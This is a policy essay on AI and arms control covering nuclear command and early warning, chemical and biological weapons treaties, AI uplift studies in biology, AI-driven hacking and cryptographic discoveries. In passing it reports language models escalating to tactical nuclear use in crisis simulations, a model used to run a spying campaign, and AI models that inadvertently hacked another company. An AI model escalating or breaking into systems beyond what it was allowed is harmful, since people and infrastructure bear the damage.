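Armed forces already use AI close to nuclear decisions. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, for analysing large streams of data. Daryl Kimball quotes him in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech calling for limits. Kimball argues that the speed AI allows may weaken human oversight of key decisions and of the plans behind them.

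A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take 10 to 15 minutes. After officers have detected and assessed a launch, a president might have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. AI does not change the flight time, but sceptics argue that it could leave more time for the decision. If software cut the assessment from four minutes to one, the president would have three more minutes to think. The president would gain that time only if commanders didn't use it to prepare a faster retaliation, which the other side would then try to match.

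Outsiders can't measure this inside a real command, so they rely on simulations. In "AI Arms and Influence" (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival states in 21 crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline. This is a reason not to use such models for crisis advice under time pressure. It is weaker evidence about actual risk, because no government is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use, newer models may behave differently, and a game has no real consequences.

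### Errors in early warning

False alarms are much older than AI. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had run a training tape on the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five.

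Better software would not remove the problem of false alarms. Suppose the chance that a real attack begins on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and the system always detects one but also raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Then only one alarm in eleven is real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, half of all alarms would still be false, and officers who had seen very few false alarms might be more likely to believe the next one.

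*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore research school, adds that engineers have little data for training or testing such a system, that an enemy could tamper with that data, and that a machine's recommendation can look more objective than it is. The best evidence on that last point is "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024), for which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI. Those who knew almost nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, and trained officers may do better.

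Sceptics can point out that simple machines raised the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 and people caught them, and that AI could help people catch such errors sooner by comparing satellite, radar and other data. This is a good argument for using AI as a second check, but not for using it to replace the officer who doubts a warning.

### Finding missiles and submarines

Missiles on trucks survive by moving. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, an hour-old satellite image narrows its location to a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres. A ten-minute-old image narrows it to about 140 square kilometres, because the area grows with the square of the delay. AI helps most by shortening the time analysts take to read the images, which is part of that delay.

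In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri trained neural networks to find surface-to-air missile sites across some 90,000 square kilometres of south-east China. Analysts who checked only the sites the networks flagged took 42 minutes on average, compared with 60 hours for a search by eye, and were about as accurate, at 90%. But those sites were fixed and had a distinctive layout, and nobody was trying to fool the software. Mobile launchers can use tunnels, decoys and bad weather to avoid detection. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew roughly 1,500 strikes against Iraq's Scud missile force without a confirmed kill of a mobile launcher. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but an attacker would also have to destroy nearly all the launchers at once, because a few surviving launchers could still destroy cities.

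Submarines are even harder to find, since seawater blocks radar and most light. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), from the Australian National University, combined expert judgements about future sensors, rather than results from trials at sea, and concluded that the oceans were at least likely to become transparent by the 2050s. In 2019, Owen Cote of MIT argued that American successes in tracking Soviet submarines had depended on noisy boats and favourable geography, and that quiet American submarines in the open ocean remained very hard to detect. If he is right, better tracking would threaten China well before it threatened the United States, because Chinese submarines are louder and have to pass through narrow waters.

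A government may react to an adversary's AI before that AI works. In a 2018 RAND report that drew on workshops with nuclear and AI specialists, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn concluded that the effect of AI depends at least as much on what adversaries believe it can do as on what it can do. A state that fears its missiles are vulnerable can build more of them or prepare to launch on warning.

### Promises of human control

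On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was politically notable because China had declined two months earlier to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which contained a similar point. But it mentioned only the decision itself. France and the United Kingdom go further, promising human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, which would cover the warning data that reach a leader.

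A year later, the UN General Assembly went further in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies ruling out AI that could "autonomously initiate" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks. Mexico, which proposed the resolution, stressed that it created no new process and had no budgetary cost.

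The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Before the committee vote, Russia's delegate argued that nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter first, as part of wider talks on strategic stability (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). He added that any commitment would be speculative while states lacked a shared definition of AI or of human control. RSIS reports that the three Western powers objected because the text ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and that China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan found the text too narrow because AI also creates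 nuclear risks outside command systems.

The Western complaint has some basis, because the preamble mentions only the help AI could give to disarmament, such as better verification. But Australia, a close American ally, also wanted more balance and still voted in favour. The Russian point about definitions is stronger, though it applies equally to the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on.

Support for human control of nuclear weapons has continued outside the nuclear powers. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for its members, called on nuclear-armed states to keep them under human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). AI clearly prompted these calls, which responded to the prospect of an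 accident or failure rather than to a known one. They have not yet obliged any nuclear-armed state to change its systems.

### Why nobody can check the promise

Leaders give up almost nothing by promising that a human will make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Few of them want to hand their most important power to a machine, and the promise still lets them use AI in warning, planning and targeting.

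The Lima wording is also vague enough to cover very different arrangements. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for use if an attack killed the leadership. Once commanders had switched it on, sensors looked for nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the general staff. If they detected both, a few officers in a bunker would have the authority to launch. Moscow could truthfully have said that humans controlled the decision. A president would also satisfy the Lima wording by approving a strike because one AI system had reported an attack and another had recommended a response.

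To verify that humans control a nuclear command system, inspectors would have to examine its software and procedures. States guard these more closely than almost anything else, since knowledge of the system could help an enemy disable it. Even a full inspection would show only how the system worked that day, because engineers could install different software afterward.

Because a violation would almost certainly go undetected, the promise holds only while leaders see no advantage in breaking it. They probably see none today. That could change in a state that came to fear losing its leadership or its missiles in the first minutes of a war, the fear that led to Perimeter. Governments could still describe their procedures to one another or let foreign officers watch an exercise. Resolution 80/23 encourages them to share such information voluntarily, but only "without prejudice to national security",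 so each government decides how much to reveal.

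## The biological and chemical weapons conventions

Outsiders cannot check a promise about nuclear command, but governments have decades of experience with bans on chemical and biological weapons. Nearly every country belongs to both the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, but only the chemical convention has an international inspectorate. Both treaties cover materials that hospitals, laboratories and factories also need.

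### The chemical ban and its inspectors

Under the chemical convention, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in amounts that fit that purpose. The ban therefore extends to chemicals that nobody has invented yet. For routine checks, negotiators sorted known chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules, by how much legitimate use each has. Governments declare the plants that handle these chemicals above set amounts, along with many factories that make other organic chemicals. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student conference, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, assesses the declarations and checks their accuracy by sending inspectors to the declared sites.

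The convention also lets any party request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, declared or not. The accused state may shield sensitive equipment but can't refuse the inspection, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No government has requested one. A request could expose the accuser's intelligence sources and provoke a counter-request, and if the inspectors found nothing, the accused would claim to be innocent.

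The OPCW has done best with weapons that governments admitted having. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes that its members had declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had kept using chemical weapons.

OPCW members can also outvote a minority. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks. In 2019 they used a simplified procedure that needs no ratification to add to the schedules the type of nerve agent used in the Salisbury poisoning of March 2018. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the poisoning.

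The OPCW has about 500 staff. Its members approved €82.9 million for 2026, about 40% of it for verification, and called on 32 members in arrears to pay, according to the OPCW's *Programme and Budget of the OPCW 2026–2027* (2025). The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. In its *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India noted that 241 a year was normal before the pandemic, while praising the budget for having no nominal growth, which means that its real value falls as prices rise. Roughly 5,000 industrial sites are open to inspection, so 241 visits a year would reach the average site about once every 20 years, although inspectors visit riskier sites more often.

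### The biological ban without them

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Governments are also supposed to send one another annual reports on their laboratories, but many do not. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, likens the convention to a gentleman's agreement.

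Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and trade secrets, and the talks stopped that year. The objection had a technical basis, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon. Fluegel reports that some experts increasingly think true verification may be impossible. Chemical inspectors face the same problem, but a military chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material, whereas a small sample of a living agent can be grown into a large stock within days. Inspectors can still deter some cheating even if they cannot prove that a laboratory is innocent.

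The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has a support unit of four people in Geneva. In December 2022 a review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification among its seven topics. The conference had opened two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the demand for strengthening the convention is older than the current concern about AI. The conference also proposed two standing mechanisms, one to review scientific advances and one to help poorer members with peaceful biology.

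The BWC working group missed its December 2025 deadline, and that month Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting of parties. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates at the August 2026 session refused in plenary to confirm paragraphs they had already accepted in private. The Brazilian chair, Frederico Meyer, told them, "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody." By the end of the session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the text. But the group works by consensus, and nobody is bound by any paragraph until all have accepted the whole report.

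Some remaining disputes are decades old. Importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporters want to keep control of their export licences. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned the words "legally binding" in the passage on verification and resisted letting non-member donors such as the European Union pay into a fund for the cooperation mechanism. The talks made progress on science, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out the agreement on annual reports to the parties.

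The last session opened on 7 December 2026. UN secretary-general António Guterres warned delegates that "Technology is outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it" (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*). Meyer had opened the August session by citing reports that AI had designed new viruses. Both men used AI to argue for urgency, but AI hasn't changed what the delegations disagree about. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding" (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)).

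### How much AI helps a beginner

AI has helped novices far more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so the novices were not using them to full effect.

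The largest laboratory trial found a much smaller effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that together imitate producing a virus, working with a harmless virus. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff judging the results did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

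AI users did better at some stages. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and AI users got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn handling better by watching than by reading.

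Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so they could have missed a real benefit. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone working in secret would have to obtain. The models date from mid-2025. At METR's estimated rate of one doubling every 131 days, the time horizon has doubled about four times since then, but nobody knows how much of that progress carries over to laboratory work.

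*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the wider research and reaches a similar conclusion. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own fields. Researchers have used AI to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, but no published study shows AI designing a new human pathogen that was then made and tested. The review also cites an analysis that disputes whether the laboratory results are reassuring, arguing that researchers overstate the barrier of hands-on skill and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. Accurate guidance does not prove that a beginner could follow it, so the disagreement will remain until someone repeats the laboratory trial with newer models.

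Company tests have so far done little to settle the question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Some used Beam and others used Kimi K3, an existing model, without knowing which they had. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The trial measures only how much more Beam helps than a model people can already use. If every developer compares its model with the previous release, each increase in risk can look small even as the total grows.

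### Bans that depend on purpose

Both conventions allow most materials and equipment and forbid certain purposes. Inspectors have to infer purpose from clues such as unexplained quantities of material, missing records, or staff whose skills don't match the stated work. AI could remove some of these clues. A small team with good software may need fewer specialists and fewer failed experiments, and design work on a rented server leaves nothing in the building for an inspector to find.

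Neither treaty bans general-purpose models themselves. Both forbid states to help anyone acquire the weapons, but a company that releases a model for medical research is hardly doing that. AI-enabled biological tools are also widespread. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 of them in 76 countries. Researchers assessed 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

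In chemistry, AI puts pressure on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, the lists of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. Researchers once repurposed a drug-discovery model to propose toxic molecules, and within hours it listed tens of thousands of candidates. Using any of them as a weapon would already be illegal, but a plant making a chemical outside the schedules may have less to declare. The OPCW can add chemicals in about two years, as it did after the Salisbury poisonings, but no list could keep up with software that proposes thousands in an afternoon. Since a proposed molecule still has to be made, inspecting what plants are able to produce would work better than extending the list indefinitely.

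Lower barriers to expertise matter most for private groups, which neither treaty binds directly. Both treaties require governments to outlaw work on these weapons at home, and the Security Council extended a similar duty to every state in 2004. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. It turned to a nerve agent and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Nobody can say whether a modern AI model would have solved the cult's biological problems, but these models are good at troubleshooting.

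### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the BWC, with the help of "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had opposed a verification protocol for more than two decades. Russia called Trump's idea "brilliant". Fluegel urged diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening whatever the proposal's technical merits, because American attention could revive other parts of the convention.

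The White House published no plan. According to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, the American delegation submitted no working paper to the December session in Geneva and held a lunchtime event instead. Its official flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He also said AI might eventually support verification measures, but he did not explain how, and he did not mention AI when he returned to verification in his last paragraph. When the August 2026 session opened, it had only one working paper, from Iran, on attacks against medical and biological facilities.

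AI could still make existing checks easier. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that states have not agreed to, but can help them collect and compare information. For example, software could compare a country's annual report with its scientific papers and purchases.

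Someone would then have to investigate what the software found. If 10 of the world's laboratories were doing banned work and 50,000 were not, a program that flagged all 10 and 1% of the innocent ones would list 510 laboratories, 500 of them innocent. An inspectorate could visit the most suspicious, but the BWC has no inspectors and gives nobody a right of entry. AI verification would therefore be more immediately useful to the OPCW, which already has declarations to analyse and inspectors to send.

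### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A design made on a computer is harmless until someone turns it into physical material, which for biology usually means ordering or making DNA. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check what customers order and whether they have a legitimate reason to want it. Several large suppliers have done so voluntarily since 2009. A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise it. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary.

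Screening suits the problem better than most controls on software, because it works whichever model the customer used. But it costs money, so suppliers that skimp on it can charge less, and a customer refused in one country can try another. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site. Chan and colleagues add that AI-assisted design is straining existing screening methods. Governments could deal with the first two problems by passing similar national laws, without a new treaty. BWC parties could help by agreeing at a review conference that their duty to prevent biological weapons at home includes regulating DNA suppliers.

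### What each body could take on

Under its present powers, the OPCW could restore the lost inspections, update the schedules more often and use AI to choose which plants to visit. Its scientific advisers have had a working group on AI since 2025. It mainly lacks money and a member willing to request a challenge inspection. Routinely inspecting AI developers would need a change to the treaty, since their offices contain no chemicals to declare. A single opposing vote can block an amendment, and if it passes, every state that voted for it must ratify it.

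The BWC's members can decide by consensus at the 2027 review conference to create the science mechanism, enlarge the support unit and open formal discussions on verification. None of these steps requires ratification. Meyer wants the decisions ready to apply at once, because the following conference is not due until 2032. According to an automatic UN transcript of the August session, a compromise would let the proposed verification group discuss prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment. Compulsory visits would need a new protocol or an amendment, which would bind only the states that accepted it.

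If the working group fails, many governments may refuse to spend another four years on it. CBW Events reports that individual delegates already talk about moving some of the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. This move could support investigations after a suspected attack, but the protocol does not prohibit developing the weapons, the stage where AI would help most.

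## AI hacking and code-breaking, and the UN rules for cyberspace

A cyberattack needs only software and a network connection, while making a chemical or biological weapon requires handling physical material, so an AI model that programs well can do much more of the work in a cyberattack. Hacking is also where AI capability rose most visibly in 2026. The rules governments already had for cyberspace are mostly voluntary, and no UN body has inspectors to enforce them.

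### More flaws than anyone can fix

In April 2026 Anthropic held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. That June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to turn a flaw in a program into a working break-in, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, shortly before the US government forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), by September OpenAI had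 a model, Astra, that reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and it planned to limit the strongest capabilities to trusted testers at first.

More than 100,000 software flaws had entered the public record for 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from at most 700 to about 1,400. However, recorded flaws can be repaired, and part of the increase comes from defenders looking harder.

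Software flaws take longer to fix than to find. According to a November report in Infosecurity Magazine, VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, has told organisations to get ready for patches that will address "decades of technical debt".

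In June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about frontier models and cyberattacks. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes it as saying "The timeline is not years, it is months". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter from August in which OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies gave a similar estimate and called for "collective action". Both are responses to AI capability, but they are mainly requests for companies and the operators of hospitals and water plants to improve their defences, rather than requests for a treaty.

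### Eleven norms and a permanent forum

In 2015 a Group of Governmental Experts from 20 countries agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace during peacetime. The General Assembly then called on all UN members to follow them. Under the norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure, attack emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. They should also answer requests for help, protect supply chains, and encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

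The norms apply whether or not an attacker uses AI. Suppose a criminal in one country directs an AI agent, running on rented servers in a second, to shut down a hospital in a third. The third country's government can ask the second's to stop the attack, and under the norms the second should help. But the agent could move to servers elsewhere before an official has read the request. The second government may also know nothing of the attack until it is over, and the norm on territory covers only what a government "knowingly" allows.

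Espionage is a larger gap because the norms do not forbid it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Even if everyone accepted that account, it would be hard to say which norm China had broken.

For two decades the UN handled rules for cyberspace through temporary groups, whose mandates states had to renegotiate every few years. In July 2025 a working group open to all UN members agreed to replace them with a permanent body, usually called the Global Mechanism. It has a plenary session each year, a review conference every five years, and two thematic groups, one of which works on helping poorer countries build up their defences. States planned an organisational session for March 2026 and a first substantive plenary for July, so the body spent much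 of its first year getting set up.

The Global Mechanism works by consensus. It can discuss AI-assisted attacks, propose further norms and maintain a directory, opened in 2024, in which more than 100 governments list diplomats and technical staff to contact in an emergency. It cannot investigate an attack, name the culprit or give instructions to an AI company. The directory is the most useful part during an attack that takes only hours, because governments can use it without first reaching consensus.

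### The cybercrime convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is a legally binding treaty that covers crimes by individuals, not what states do to one another. Parties must outlaw acts such as breaking into computers and interfering with data, and help each other collect electronic evidence. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, five years after creating the committee that wrote it. Russia had pushed for the treaty long before AI agents could hack, so AI does not explain the demand for it.

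About 70 states and the European Union signed the convention at or soon after a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, including China, Russia and the United Kingdom. The United States did not sign there. States can sign until the end of 2026. The convention enters into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and in early 2026 ratification had barely begun. Many governments meanwhile use the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which covers similar offences and has about 80 parties.

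Once in force, the UN convention would help police pursue someone who tells an AI agent to rob a bank, because the agent is then a tool. It fits badly when nobody intended the break-in, because its main offences require intent. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models "inadvertently hacked" the AI company Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The convention will also not do much about hackers who work for a government, since a party can refuse to cooperate where it sees a threat to its sovereignty or security. Human rights groups fear that governments will use its broad rules on sharing evidence against critics and journalists.

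### The encryption discoveries

Encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest systems still in wide use, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to make a very large number. The public record for solving an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's AI agent Devin, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude.

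The agents worked from existing open-source software, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), so these were mainly advances in engineering. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of data-centre chips could now break 1024-bit keys. Most websites that use RSA have 2048-bit keys, which take roughly four billion times as much work to break, according to ratings by NIST, the US standards institute.

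That figure assumes that nobody finds better mathematics. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use. But in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that internet users rely on today. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly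 could with enough compute.

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google informed the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, and its National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. According to VandeHei, the private conversations began in the summer. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, saying his firm had received a briefing too. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, told journalists that the agency heard from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

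Everyone else found out on 2 December, when the NSA and two other agencies announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on the same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own moves forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional.

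This is unusually good evidence that AI capability creates demand for rules, because officials acted on a specific discovery that a model had helped make. But AI was not the only cause. Donald Trump had already ordered a faster move to post-quantum encryption in June, and governments had been preparing for quantum computers for years. Outsiders can't judge whether human mathematicians would soon have found the same weaknesses, because the details are secret.

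No international body took part in these decisions. No treaty requires a government or a company to report a mathematical weakness abroad, and telling the Global Mechanism would have meant telling every UN member, including those most likely to exploit it. The mechanism also has no laboratory to check such a claim and no procedure for keeping it secret. Under the norm on reporting flaws, states should share information about remedies, which the United States did by telling everyone to change systems. It could therefore follow the norm and still decide, with only a few companies and allies, what the rest of the world would learn.

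### Whether to slow the research

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times account that the NSA asked both companies to halt the research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a later Reuters report on possible rules that would require government clearances for sensitive code-breaking research, restrict what commercial users can do, and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. Reuters' sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's at a near standstill since November.

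These accounts rest on unnamed sources. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the companies' statement announced no pause, and on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for one.

The security case for restriction is that encryption takes years to replace, while an attack can spread as soon as someone steals or publishes it. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so a weakness found today could expose those messages as well as new ones. A pause would leave less to steal while banks and governments replace their encryption.

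Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that dangerous details should be kept secret but not that research should slow down. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), she argues that people can trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article discloses. The cryptographer Matthew Green had argued in July that this is the best time for AI to become good at testing ciphers, because the world is now choosing its next generation of them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

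The value of a pause depends largely on how far ahead the American companies are. If replacing the old encryption takes four years and a foreign laboratory is one year behind, a pause reduces the risk of theft but leaves three years in which the foreign laboratory may have the attack anyway. Goldwasser's argument is therefore strong against a long or general halt. It is weaker against a short delay to one line of work that has already found a serious weakness, since defenders mainly need to know that they should switch. Giving a code-breaking agency the proposed first look is also a problem, because the agency has reasons to keep a weakness secret.

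### What states could report instead

A treaty restricting cyberattacks, or AI research that could lead to them, would be very hard to verify. Researchers test a defence by attacking it, so an inspector would find the same programs and skills in a lawful laboratory as in a military one. Inspection is also harder because states need to keep the software flaws they exploit secret. A flaw loses its value once the other side knows where it is, whereas a missile still works after inspectors have counted it.

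AI may make attribution (establishing who carried out an attack) harder. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits and custom-made tools, which are weaker evidence if many groups use the same model. A company that runs a model on its own servers may have records of what the attacker typed, but nobody has such records when the attacker runs a downloaded model.

The September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal trade secrets by hacking shows how difficult it is to check whether such a promise is kept. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Outsiders could count detected intrusions, but could not tell whether the agreement had caused the fall or the hackers had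 become better at hiding.

Governments could agree to report events more easily than they could agree to limit capabilities. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given manufacturers 24 hours to report a flaw in their products after learning that attackers are actively exploiting it. The duty covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, so it reaches well beyond Europe without a treaty. States could do something similar for AI agents by promising to warn one another when an agent attacks systems abroad, whether or not anyone intended the attack. They could send these warnings through the contacts listed in the UN directory. A government that kept quiet would risk being exposed by the victim, which usually has its own evidence.

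Governments that share encryption weaknesses would need to take more care over who receives the reports. A 2021 Chinese rule requires companies to report software flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry passes reports on to bodies linked to China's intelligence service. Governments would be very unlikely to send one another working attacks if these could reach intelligence services. They could agree to announce only which systems are unsafe, what should replace them and by when.

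*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that even the limited American announcement caused confusion, and experts had to explain that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. A company could make such a warning more credible without revealing its method by solving a public challenge that nobody else can solve. But this would also show rivals that a solution exists, which is a reason to wait until the most important systems have switched encryption.

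## Export controls on chips and models

Export controls let a government keep a technology from other countries without a treaty or foreign consent, because its own customs officers and courts enforce them. In 2026 the United States applied such controls to the chips that run AI and, for 18 days, to two AI models.

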